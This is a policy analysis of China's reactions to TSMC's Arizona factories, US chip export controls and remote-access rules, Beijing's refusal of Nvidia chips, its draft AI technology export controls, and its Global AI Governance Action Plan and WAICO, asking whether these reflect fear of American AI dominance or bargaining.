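TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is building factories near Phoenix, Arizona. It describes the project as the largest foreign direct investment in American history. China's ministries have mostly accepted that America may build chip factories, but have objected to the conditions on CHIPS Act subsidies. TSMC's factories are different because Beijing claims Taiwan as Chinese territory and can treat whatever leaves the island as a loss. The Taiwan Affairs Office (TAO), which handles Beijing's policy towards the island, has attacked the project repeatedly since late 2025.

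### What TSMC has built and promised

TSMC chose Arizona in 2020 and promised to spend $12 billion there. By November 2026 the figure was $265 billion, China News Service reported, citing TSMC's website. The first factory began mass production of 4-nanometre chips in the last quarter of 2024. (The number names a generation of technology and no longer measures anything on the chip. Smaller numbers mean newer technology.) TSMC has finished building the second factory, is installing its machines, and expects it to produce 3-nanometre chips from the third quarter of 2027.

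On 4 December 2026 TSMC broke ground on a fifth factory in Arizona. The site will eventually make every generation of chips from 4 nanometres to A14, roughly 1.4 nanometres, according to 三立新聞網's *張忠謀圓夢！台積亞利桑那5廠動土 黃仁勳也來祝賀*, a Taiwanese television report. *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the finished site will have 12 plants and a research centre on 2,000 acres. Some of the plants will do packaging, which joins processors to memory and is essential for AI chips.

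President Trump told the crowd at the ceremony that TSMC's investment had reached $365 billion, and some news reports repeated this. TSMC said the figure was still $265 billion, according to The Phoenix Focal's *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026). Most of that money is still only pledged. By July, Taiwan's economics ministry had approved $44 billion of TSMC's investment in its American subsidiary, according to a question at a TAO briefing. TSMC also plans to spend more than $20 billion on a factory in Texas for 2-nanometre or more advanced chips, and a subsidiary has applied for tax relief there.

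### The 2026 trade agreement

On 15 January 2026 the American and Taiwanese representative offices signed a memorandum on chips and investment. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet*, Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI. Taiwan will provide credit guarantees for at least another $250 billion. In return, Washington will charge no more than 15 per cent in "reciprocal" tariffs on Taiwanese goods.

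Chips have separate terms, which apply if Washington imposes the national-security tariffs on semiconductors that it has been preparing. A Taiwanese company building a plant in America may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying these tariffs, and 1.5 times its capacity once the plant is complete. For a plant with a capacity of 100,000 wafers a year, the company could import 250,000 wafers' worth of chips a year tariff-free during construction and 150,000 afterwards. Taiwan could therefore go on making most of the chips it sells to Americans, since a company that used the whole of the later allowance would make 40 per cent of its American supply in America and import the other 60 per cent.

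A broader Agreement on Reciprocal Trade followed in February. It refers to the January memorandum and cannot take effect until Taiwan's legislature has reviewed it, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. That month an American court ruled Trump's original tariffs unlawful, and Washington began replacing them under trade law, according to Taiwan's public broadcaster PTS. In July Washington announced a 10 per cent duty on some Taiwanese goods. In late November American investigators recommended a rate of 15 per cent, including the ordinary tariff, but the rate will not be final until early 2027. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said the government would send the memorandum and the agreement to the legislature once the rate was final, Newtalk reported.

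The United States had still not finalized its chip tariffs in June, when Cheng said that Taipei wanted its quotas and exemptions settled first and that, until then, "the later the better" (中央社's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026)). TSMC has gone ahead in Arizona without waiting for these decisions.

### The mainland's vocabulary

China's Taiwan Affairs Office attacked TSMC's American expansion before the agreement was signed on 15 January 2026. On 10 December 2025, its spokesman Chen Binhua responded to remarks by Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, who had supported the expansion. Chen accused Lai's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) of eroding the island's industrial foundations, according to Newsgd's *DPP authorities slammed for hollowing out Taiwan's industrial strengths*. On 14 January, the office spoke of American "economic plundering".

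A week later another spokesman, Peng Qing'en, called the deal a "complete capitulation" (Li, 2026, *Taiwan-US trade deal slammed as 'sellout'*, China Daily). Peng was also asked about Lai's hope that TSMC would stay in America for the long term, and he replied that Americans saw Taiwan as a "pawn" for containing China, a "cash cow" for arms makers and an "ATM" for bringing factories home (translated in Taiwan Security Monitor, *Taiwan Affairs Office*).

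The same few phrases returned whenever TSMC announced or planned something new.

| Chinese term | Translation | Who used it about TSMC in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 掏空 (*taokong*) | Hollowing out | Zhang Han of the TAO, 22 July; People's Daily's overseas edition, 6 August |
| 美积电 (*Meijidian*) | "American TSMC" | China News Service headline, 17 July |
| 倚美谋独 (*yi Mei mou du*) | Relying on America to seek independence | Chen Binhua, 8 July; Zhang Han, 22 July |
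| 投名状 (*toumingzhuang*) | The proof of loyalty a gang demands of a recruit | Chen Binhua, 8 July |
| 跪美卖台 (*gui Mei mai Tai*) | Kneeling to America and selling out Taiwan | Zhang Han, 22 July; Zhu Fenglian of the TAO, 2 December |
| 大抽血 (*da chouxue*) | Draining of blood | Zhu Fenglian, 2 December |
| 以台制华 (*yi Tai zhi Hua*) | Using Taiwan to contain China | Zhu Fenglian, 2 December |

The pun *Meijidian* replaces the character for Taiwan in *Taijidian*, TSMC's short name in Chinese, with the one for America. The worry behind it exists in Taiwan. 看台海, a mainland outlet on Taiwan affairs, cites an exchange from March 2025 in which Taiwan's then economics minister, Kuo Jyh-huei, answered fears that TSMC would become American. At the TAO's briefings on 8 and 22 July, reporters used the pun in their questions, and the officials did not repeat it in their published answers. According to China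 News Service, Chen said only that the further the DPP went down the wrong road, the more the fears of people in Taiwan would come true. But in its headlines, the news agency asked whether TSMC was "really" turning American.

The overseas edition of *People's Daily* made the case at greatest length, in an article from Taipei by Wang Lingxi. Wang argues that the DPP promised to keep TSMC's roots and its most advanced technology in Taiwan, and broke that promise when the company announced another $100 billion for Arizona on 16 July. Wang mainly cites Kuo's assurance to legislators in 2025 that TSMC would not make 2-nanometre or 1.6-nanometre chips in America "next year", and writes that events have since slapped Kuo in the face. But on the wording Wang quotes, Kuo was right, because he was talking about 2026, and at the end of that year the Arizona site was making 4-nanometre chips, with 3-nanometre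 production still months away. Wang has a stronger case on the broader promise, since TSMC now intends to make chips of 2 nanometres and below in Arizona. Whether that breaks the promise depends on whether Taiwan has moved on to something newer by then.

### Who is meant to listen

These statements are addressed mainly to people in Taiwan. In December 2025 the TAO urged "all sectors of Taiwan society" to oppose Lai's policy, in Taiwan Security Monitor's translation. Nearly all the critics in Wang's article are Taiwanese, including a Taipei city councillor who once won an engineering prize at TSMC, a Kaohsiung councillor, the head of a technology think tank and several anonymous internet users. Wang closes with a proverb in Minnan, a language widely spoken in Taiwan, about an eel that cannot see the way out because something is covering its head.

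China News Service used the same method in November. Its report consists almost entirely of extracts from Taiwanese newspapers, including an Economic Daily News editorial expressing fear that Taiwan would be reduced from an "indispensable creator" to a supplier of parts. Such fears are common in Taiwan, and the mainland's version adds that America is robbing the island with the DPP's help. A voter who believes this has less reason to resist unification. The language was also useful in 2026 because Taiwan held local elections in late November, though Zhu used it again on 2 December, after the vote.

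The TAO would have reason to talk this way even if nobody in Beijing worried about American AI, so its complaints are weak evidence that Chinese leaders fear a dominance bid. Chen, Zhang and Zhu also did not mention AI in their published answers about TSMC. All three spoke of damage to Taiwan's industry or its people and said nothing about what America would do with the chips. Asked about the Texas factory, which would make some of the world's most advanced chips, Zhu described the transfer of high-end production as a step in the emptying of Taiwan's chip industry, according to China Central Television.

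Peng even stressed that the American plants are much less profitable than those in Taiwan, citing reports that their labour costs are more than twice as high, their depreciation is up to four times as high and their gross profit margin is one-eighth as large. Wang similarly quotes TSMC's chief financial officer as saying that building a factory in America costs four to five times as much as in Taiwan. These figures help to persuade Taiwanese readers that their most valuable company is making a sacrifice for somebody else. An official who wanted to warn Beijing about American power would more likely emphasise how much the factories will produce.

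### Replies from TSMC, Taipei and Washington

In Wang's own account, TSMC gives a commercial reason for building in Arizona, saying it wants to put its most advanced manufacturing and packaging close to customers such as Apple and Nvidia. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, also promised to keep investing in Taiwan, where the company plans 13 more advanced factories and packaging plants over the next several years.

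Taiwan's government relies heavily on that number. Cabinet spokesperson Michelle Lee said in July that the 13 plants would help keep most of TSMC's capacity and its best technology at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). The economics ministry added that TSMC already runs 19 advanced plants on the island. If the company builds everything it has announced, Taiwan will have 32 and Arizona 12. The comparison is rough because plants vary in size, but it suggests that the industry is staying in Taiwan. However, the government has good reason to be reassuring, and TSMC could change its plans for Taiwan, as it has repeatedly done for Arizona.

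Washington justifies the investment by pointing to America's dependence on foreign chipmaking. The Commerce Department says that America's share of the world's chip fabrication fell from 37 per cent in 1990 to less than 10 per cent in 2024, which left the country relying on "brittle global supply chains" for everything from phones to weapons. This is an argument for prudent competitiveness, but the department also says it wants to secure America's "technological and industrial leadership" and make the country the global centre for next-generation technology.

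Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has made Taipei's assurances harder to believe, and Beijing's spokesmen can quote him when they accuse America of stripping the island. In January he said of the chip supply chain that America would "bring it all over so we become self-sufficient", according to NTD's *US, Taiwan Reach $500 Billion Chips Deal*. He has also said the goal is to move 40 per cent of Taiwan's supply chain, a remark Peng attacked, according to gmt8press' *The US side stated that the goal is to move 40%* (2026). Neither goal appears in the terms that the Commerce Department published.

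### Factories as preparation for war

A Chinese strategist could see a more alarming purpose in the Arizona factories than the TAO does. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building chip factories in the United States as insurance against a war over Taiwan. A United States that could make its own AI chips would lose less if such a war destroyed TSMC's factories on the island, and a president might then take greater risks over Taiwan.

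The opposite conclusion is just as reasonable, because an America that no longer needs Taiwan's chips has one less reason to defend Taiwan, and planners in Beijing might quietly welcome that. The TAO has little reason to discuss publicly which effect they expect to be larger. It could hardly tell the Taiwanese that the mainland benefits when America depends on them less, or that Beijing had been counting on that dependence to restrain Washington.

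The TAO comes closest to a strategic accusation when it says the United States is "using Taiwan to contain China". Peng and Zhu both mentioned this alongside the factories, but neither explained how the factories would help contain China. They described Taiwan as a pawn in containment and, separately, as an ATM for American manufacturing, and they placed TSMC's investment under the second complaint.

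An article for Chinese officers that made the connection would be much stronger evidence of fear. It might estimate the year in which America could fight without Taiwanese chips and argue that the PLA must be ready before then. Such an argument would be dangerous, because a state that expects its position to worsen has a reason to act early. The construction schedule only weakly supports this argument. TSMC began mass production in Arizona more than four years after choosing the state, and it has only just started on the fifth factory there, so American dependence on Taiwan will decline slowly.

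The fear that Washington wants the factories to cut off China's chip supply would be harder to justify. TSMC relies on American tools and software, and Washington already uses that reliance to stop the company from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, so moving production to Arizona adds little to its power.

Trump has given stronger grounds for accusing America of seeking dominance. Wang reports that in early July Trump called for America to have 50 to 60 per cent of the world's chip capacity by the time he leaves office. That share is hard to explain as self-sufficiency across all kinds of chip, although America has most of the world's AI computing power and might use half the world's AI chips itself. Wang used the quotation to explain why TSMC yielded less than two weeks later and to embarrass the DPP, although *People's Daily* could have used it to accuse America of hegemony.

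## What China's responses to export controls reveal

China has answered American export controls with actions as well as complaints, and some of the actions hurt China itself. The actions are better evidence of what its leaders believe than slogans about TSMC, but they could have several motives. Leaders who feared American dominance through AI would try to get computing power by any available means. Leaders who wanted relief from controls would choose countermeasures they could suspend in exchange for a concession. Leaders who wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers would keep American chips out even after Washington allowed the sales. Leaders who mainly wanted to punish the United States would look for steps that hurt Americans and did little harm to China.

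| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | |
| 21 May 2023 | | Bars operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips |
| 3 July 2023 | | Announces export licences for gallium and germanium |
| 17 October 2023 | Extends the chip controls to more products and countries | Three days later, announces export licences for graphite |
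| 2 December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | The next day, bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (now suspended until 27 January 2027) |
| 9 December 2024 | | Opens an antitrust investigation of Nvidia |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs steeply and requires licences for Nvidia's H20 chip | Requires export licences for seven rare earths (still in force) |
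| July 2025 | Agrees to license H20 sales | Summons Nvidia over suspected security flaws in the H20 |
| September 2025 | Extends its blacklists to the subsidiaries of listed companies (suspended that November for a year) | |
| 9 October 2025 | | Adds five rare earths, and foreign goods that contain Chinese ones (now suspended until 10 January 2027) |
| January 2026 | Opens sales of Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review | By June, is blocking purchases of permitted American chips |
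| April 2026 | | Orders Meta to undo its purchase of the AI company Manus |
| June 2026 | Has added companies to its list of "Chinese military companies" | Cuts off dual-use exports to 10 American entities and bars 46 companies' products from government procurement |
| 16 October 2026 | | Proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies |
| October 2026 | Tells federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI | Protests on 21 October |
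| 16 November 2026 | Restricts remote access to advanced chips | Threatens countermeasures the next day |

### Minerals that China can withhold and release

Gallium and germanium are used in specialised chips, fibre optics and night-vision equipment, and China produces nearly all the world's gallium. In December 2024, Beijing stopped permitting sales of these metals to the United States "in principle", according to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). It suspended the ban for a year in November 2025 and has now extended the suspension by two months. A separate clause remained in force throughout, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes. It forbids sales of any dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users.

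China has even more power over rare earths, a group of 17 metals, because it refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply. Since April 2025 it has required licences to export rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, which are needed for the strong magnets in electric cars and missiles. In October 2025 it extended its controls to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the United States has long controlled semiconductors in this way.

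The Commerce Ministry justified the October controls on security grounds, saying that rare earths had important military uses and that China was meeting its non-proliferation obligations. In the same set of answers, the ministry complained that Washington had introduced "a string of new restrictive measures" in the 20 days after trade talks in Madrid. It also compared the American control list of over 3,000 items with China's list of about 900. Despite the official explanation, the timing and the complaints suggest that the controls were retaliation.

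What happened next looks more like bargaining. Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff and controls on critical software, so China stood to lose a great deal from its October controls. Within weeks, Xi and Trump met in South Korea and China paused its controls. In return, Washington suspended until 9 November 2026 the Affiliates Rule, which had extended its blacklists to listed companies' subsidiaries, according to GMT8 Press' *The spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce answers questions from reporters* (2025).

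The deal left the main chip controls in place. If Chinese leaders had thought a chip shortage would soon leave them at America's mercy, they would have had reason to hold out for chips. They may have asked and been refused, and Washington did open the way for H200 sales two months later. But they still gave up their strongest countermeasure for a deal that left China short of the best American chips.

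Beijing kept the controls with the clearest military use. A government that feared the American armed forces, or simply expected to fight them one day, would do the same, though the licences also give Beijing something to bargain with later. The controls harm China gradually, because foreign buyers who have lost their supply once will pay for mines and refineries elsewhere.

Beijing's behaviour in November 2026 is also consistent with bargaining. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that on 9 November Beijing extended the rare-earth pause by two months, as part of a wider suspension of countermeasures and tariffs during talks on a lasting trade deal. A week later Washington announced its rule on remote access to chips. Beijing could have let the gallium ban return on 28 November, but on 24 November it extended that suspension too. Zhou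 Mi, a researcher at a Commerce Ministry institute, told Global Times that this showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". The short extensions also let China threaten to restore both sets of controls in January.

Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, said that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), she added that officials in Beijing blamed the latest controls partly on divisions inside the Trump administration. If her second-hand account is right, they don't see the controls as part of a single American plan, and they have a reason to bypass his officials and appeal to Trump directly.

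### Retaliation at little cost

China gave up less by acting against Micron. In May 2023 its cyberspace regulator said the American company's memory chips were a security risk and barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying them. Those operators could buy from South Korean companies or from Chinese ones such as Yangtze Memory, which the US government had blacklisted five months earlier. The decision punished an American company and helped its Chinese competitors, but it did not get China more AI chips or slow American AI.

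The June 2026 measures were even more clearly punishment. After Washington added companies to its list of "Chinese military companies", the Commerce Ministry cut off dual-use exports to 10 American entities, and the Finance Ministry barred 46 companies' products from government procurement. A spokesperson said China had "no choice but to take countermeasures" and that all the American companies were "military-related" (MOFCOM, 2026). The Chinese government probably bought little from American military suppliers before the ban.

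In August the ministry defended another set of countermeasures, including an investigation into imported printers and copiers and sanctions on six American entities. Its spokesperson called China's response "generally restrained", in a translation carried by Webull (2026). These measures would do little to counter a bid for permanent American superiority, which may suggest that Chinese officials did not think they faced one. But a frightened government might also choose small measures because it could not withstand a larger fight.

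### Manus and the draft controls on AI technology

Some Chinese measures keep Chinese technology from leaving the country. In December 2025 Meta paid $2 billion for Manus, a company founded in China that had moved to Singapore. Manus makes an AI agent built largely on other companies' models. In April 2026 Chinese regulators ordered Meta to undo the deal. According to *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin 2026), this was the first time Beijing had used its security review of foreign investment to reverse a completed acquisition.

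David Lin, a former CIA analyst now at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, sees the order as a lesson for Chinese founders. In Lin's account, Beijing lets private companies compete freely for a while and then takes control of the winners. Beijing did something similar in 2020, when it halted the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group ten days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised regulators.

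The Manus order makes more sense as a way to stop founders from moving abroad and selling to Americans than as a defence against American dominance, because Meta was buying a product and a team, not a frontier model. Keeping founders in China protects its supply of AI talent, which Di Dongsheng thought could decide the competition, so fear of falling behind may have played some part. But the order could do considerable harm, because investors will pay less for a start-up they may not be allowed to sell, and ambitious founders now have a reason to leave China earlier.

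The draft controls of 16 October 2026 show more clearly which technology Beijing wants to keep in China. They cover 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. They would ban the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), companies could not export the core technology of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, or of AI agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Most governments would keep such technology secret whatever they thought of the United States.

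The draft's exemptions are wide. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and that technology already public would be exempt. New open-source releases could qualify for automatic licences. According to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), the Commerce Ministry called the revision "a routine part of technology trade management" that targeted no country, and said "the vast majority" of AI technologies would remain freely exportable. The consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters of the listed technologies have had to register in advance since the draft appeared and must keep doing so until the final list takes effect.

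Like the open release of Kimi K3, these exemptions suggest that Beijing does not expect a small lead in AI to become decisive. The solar technologies also point to a commercial motive, since China already leads that industry and has no reason to fear American dominance of it. Chinese analysts told Global Times that the country used to depend on imported technology and now has its own to protect.

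Fear may have had more influence on regulators' earlier talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to their best models. Trivium China, a research firm, described Beijing as trying to balance the competitiveness of Chinese models against security risks, among other priorities. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing by showing how much AI could help hackers. The Commerce Ministry gave a similar reason for the draft, citing systems that can write and change malicious software on their own. Washington also fears what AI can do, no matter who uses it.

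### The remote-access rule and the official replies

Chinese companies could not import the best Nvidia chips, but they could rent them in data centres abroad. The American rule of November 2026 closed this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced American chips to any data centre that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 rates just under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than a company needs to train a frontier model.

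The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Exporting advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now also requires a licence, because Washington suspects that chips sold there end up in China.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives a defensive reason for the rule, saying that it stops companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions on "sensitive American technology" (BIS, 2026). But critics in China can point to an exemption that generally lets American companies send chips to their own data centres in the five countries without a licence if they report the shipments, whereas a Malaysian company must apply for one. Washington may trust American companies more to keep Chinese customers out.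 The exemption also favours American control of foreign data centres, as one would expect from Cai Cuihong's account of Trump's second term. However, the rule formally repeals most of Biden's worldwide licensing system, which is harder to reconcile with a plan to control everyone's AI.

China's Foreign Ministry replied on 17 November. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry asked to settle the matter through consultation but threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", in the translation given by Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

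Earlier in 2026, China responded more harshly to measures that mattered less to its computing power. On 27 July, when American officials had only threatened sanctions over distillation, the Commerce Ministry issued a statement on "AI hegemonism". It told Washington to "correct its hegemonic mindset" and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that caused China "substantive harm".

On 21 October the ministry condemned the order that told American civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, although those agencies were never going to be important customers for DeepSeek or Alibaba. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that the ministry called the order "a typical act of overstretching the concept of national security" and asked Washington to "make good use of" the two governments' new dialogue on AI.

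Chinese officials answered the November rule with a phrase that the Foreign Ministry had already used about the CHIPS Act in 2022. If they chose their words according to how much a measure helped America to dominate AI, this rule should have drawn the strongest language of the three. The timing may explain why it didn't, since Trump landed in Shenzhen the day after the replies and neither government wanted to spoil the summit. Ministries may also be choosing from a small stock of phrases. When Washington made a routine addition of companies to the Entity List in October 2025, MOFCOM accused it of overstretching national security, abusing export controls and imposing long-arm jurisdiction.

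Like the complaints, the threats in these replies are not specific to AI. On the same day as the statement about AI hegemonism, the ministry reserved the right to take "all necessary measures" in response to a new American tariff of 12.5 per cent, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). An analyst could not tell from the wording of the threats alone which dispute worried Beijing more.

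### The Nvidia chips that China turned down

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia is the hardest of its responses to explain. In July 2025, Washington agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again. The same month, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible backdoors in the chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. By June 2026, according to Lin, Beijing was "actively blocking" its companies from buying advanced American chips that they could legally have acquired, to steer them towards Huawei.

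Lin gives no figures and does not say how strictly officials enforce this. Lin also favours keeping the American controls, which are easier to defend if China refuses the chips anyway. But if the description is right, this response harms China more than any of the others, because Chinese developers are short of computing power and Huawei's chips are slower.

A state that feared falling behind immediately would want every chip it could get. China's decision to block purchases is therefore evidence against the idea that its leaders expect someone to win the AI race within a year or two. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they fear American dominance over a longer period. After Washington's reversals on H20 sales, an official who expected it to stop sales again might accept slower progress now so that Huawei has the customers it needs to improve. On this view, refusing the chips is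 a prudent way to compete, motivated by fear of depending on America.

China could also be turning down second-best American chips to protect Huawei for ordinary commercial reasons, or to bargain for better ones. Its worry about backdoors may also be sincere. In 2025, American lawmakers proposed requiring exported AI chips to be able to report their location, and a Chinese security official could object to that without believing in superintelligence.

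Beijing's refusal of legal imports hurt Chinese companies less than it seemed to, as long as they could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia or buy smuggled ones. Beijing could reserve the home market for Huawei and still let China's best laboratories train models abroad. The November rule threatens that arrangement. If Chinese companies lose much of their foreign computing power after 17 February and Beijing still blocks legal purchases, its leaders probably don't expect a short race. If it quietly starts to approve them instead, it was able to refuse them earlier only because other chips were available.

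### Whether the controls slow China down

Americans disagree about whether export controls hold China back or drive it to build its own chips. Recent evidence suggests they do both. According to the Reuters report on the draft controls, the American restrictions have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, but Chinese companies are finding ways around them. Lin calls computing power China's "genuine weakness" but calls the controls "a depreciating asset", because they lose value as China develops substitutes.

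How long the export controls will hurt China affects how urgent the threat looks from Beijing. If they will hurt for five years and then stop mattering, a leader who thinks AI will develop over decades can wait, but one who thinks the next five years will be decisive cannot, and may see the controls as an attempt to settle the contest while China is weak. The Chinese ministries' statements don't reveal which view prevails, since the ministries boast that Chinese models already lead in some capabilities and also complain that the controls do serious damage.

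The controls are also changing Chinese companies in ways that could make Washington more suspicious. DeepSeek began as a hedge fund's side project and at first refused outside capital and state money. Lin reports that by June 2026 it had adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips and was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by a state-backed fund. Lin thinks it turned to state-backed investors mainly because they could provide computing power. If so, American controls helped push an independent company towards the Chinese state. By Kot's account, Washington would treat that closeness as a reason for more controls.

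## Whether China's Global AI Governance Action Plan answers fear or pursues influence

While retaliating against American controls, China was offering other governments its own programme for AI. On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published America's AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He also proposed an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Chinese leaders might want the plan and WAICO as protection, because they fear that Washington will shut China out of AI technology and the making of its rules. They might also want influence over developing countries and technical standards, whether or not they feel threatened.

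### What the plan contains

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 13 points. Most are about building and using AI, including points on industry, public services, data, energy and digital infrastructure. The plan is a conference document, not a treaty, and is worded almost entirely in phrases such as "we call for", "we encourage" and "we need to".

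The Global AI Governance Action Plan calls on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and build open-source communities across borders. It also calls on the leading AI countries to help developing ones with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and datasets. But it promises free movement only for "non-sensitive technology resources", and it doesn't define "sensitive". China's draft export controls of October 2026 fit within that exception. The American controls on advanced chips do too, if "sensitive" is read broadly.

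The action plan's safety section recommends risk assessments, stricter management of riskier systems, sharing information about threats, emergency plans and more research on how models work. The plan supports existing standards bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, but also calls for a "unified computing power standard system".

They call the United Nations "the main channel" for governing AI and support two new UN mechanisms, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly approved the 40-member panel in February 2026 over strong American objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The vote was overwhelming, and the United States was nearly alone in its opposition.

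### Whether the plan was a reply

The three-day gap between the American and Chinese plans is weak evidence that China's was a reply, because Chinese officials could not have written 13 points and prepared a conference around them in that time. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) notes that the plan builds on the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping proposed in October 2023. Xi announced that initiative one day after the Commerce Department extended its chip controls, which was also too soon for it to be a reply.

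However, Chinese officials could have been responding to American policy before the American plan was published. President Trump had ordered the plan in January 2025, to be delivered within 180 days, so they knew roughly when it would appear. Washington had also been restricting chip exports to China since 2022, a year before Xi's initiative. The dates rule out a hurried answer to one document, but American pressure may still have motivated the whole effort.

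### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The plan does not mention WAICO, which Li proposed separately. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the proposal failed to win formal approval in 2025. On 16 July 2026, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to establish the organisation. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is not part of the UN, although Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

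The first members included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. China Central Television reported that eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July. By 9 November there were 38.

Countries that sign the agreement must still ratify or accept it. According to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, making China the first member to do so. Russia's government accepted it on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. The organisation was still being set up, and Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 9 November that China would work to get it operating, with a focus on practical cooperation with developing countries, Xinhua reported.

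It is unclear who will pay for WAICO. Xinhua's summary of the agreement lists provisions on aims, structure, decision-making and membership, but mentions neither a budget nor members' contributions. If WAICO depended on Beijing for its money as well as its headquarters, it would find it hard to act against Beijing's wishes. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reported in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that WAICO had also yet to settle its leadership.

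The 2026 World AI Conference opened the day after the signing and ran until 20 July. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports more than 400,000 visits and representatives of 102 countries and international organisations. Chen Jie, a Shanghai vice-mayor, called the conference China's first high-level diplomatic event on AI.

One of the conference's further plans, from the state planning agency and other departments, covers eight areas, including better access to data and computing power, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. Outsiders can check whether China keeps that promise. If the places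 went only to WAICO's 37 other members, each would get about 27 a year, which would be useful to a small country but hardly enough to remake its technology industry.

### The case for protection

Chinese leaders have good reason to expect exclusion. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed an alliance built on exports of American AI and directed officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Washington has since organised the Pax Silica supply-chain group. When a country commits to American equipment, Chinese companies may lose it as a customer for years, and that country may also support American positions when governments set standards.

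Li warned at the 2025 conference that AI could become a "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. After the treaty was signed, a Chinese research institute explicitly contrasted an open, development-minded path through WAICO with an American path of export controls, small exclusive groups and technology blocs, according to a summary in PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*.

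The membership rules fit this interpretation fairly well. Any sovereign state may join, and according to Xinhua, members remain free to cooperate with anyone else. A government trying to lock other countries into its technology would prefer exclusive terms, though it might not be able to get them at the start.

But WAICO cannot protect China from the exclusion that hurts it most, which is from advanced chips and the machines that make them. China is short of both, and none of the signatories named in official reports produces either. The organisation could still help Chinese companies keep foreign markets and give Beijing allies in arguments over rules.

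### The case for influence

WAICO's planned work looks much like export promotion. Xinhua lists three tasks: helping members gain AI skills and access, supporting the UN, and matching supply with demand. The last includes encouraging members to adopt "AI+" programmes like China's. China has far more models, data-centre equipment and engineers to supply than most members do.

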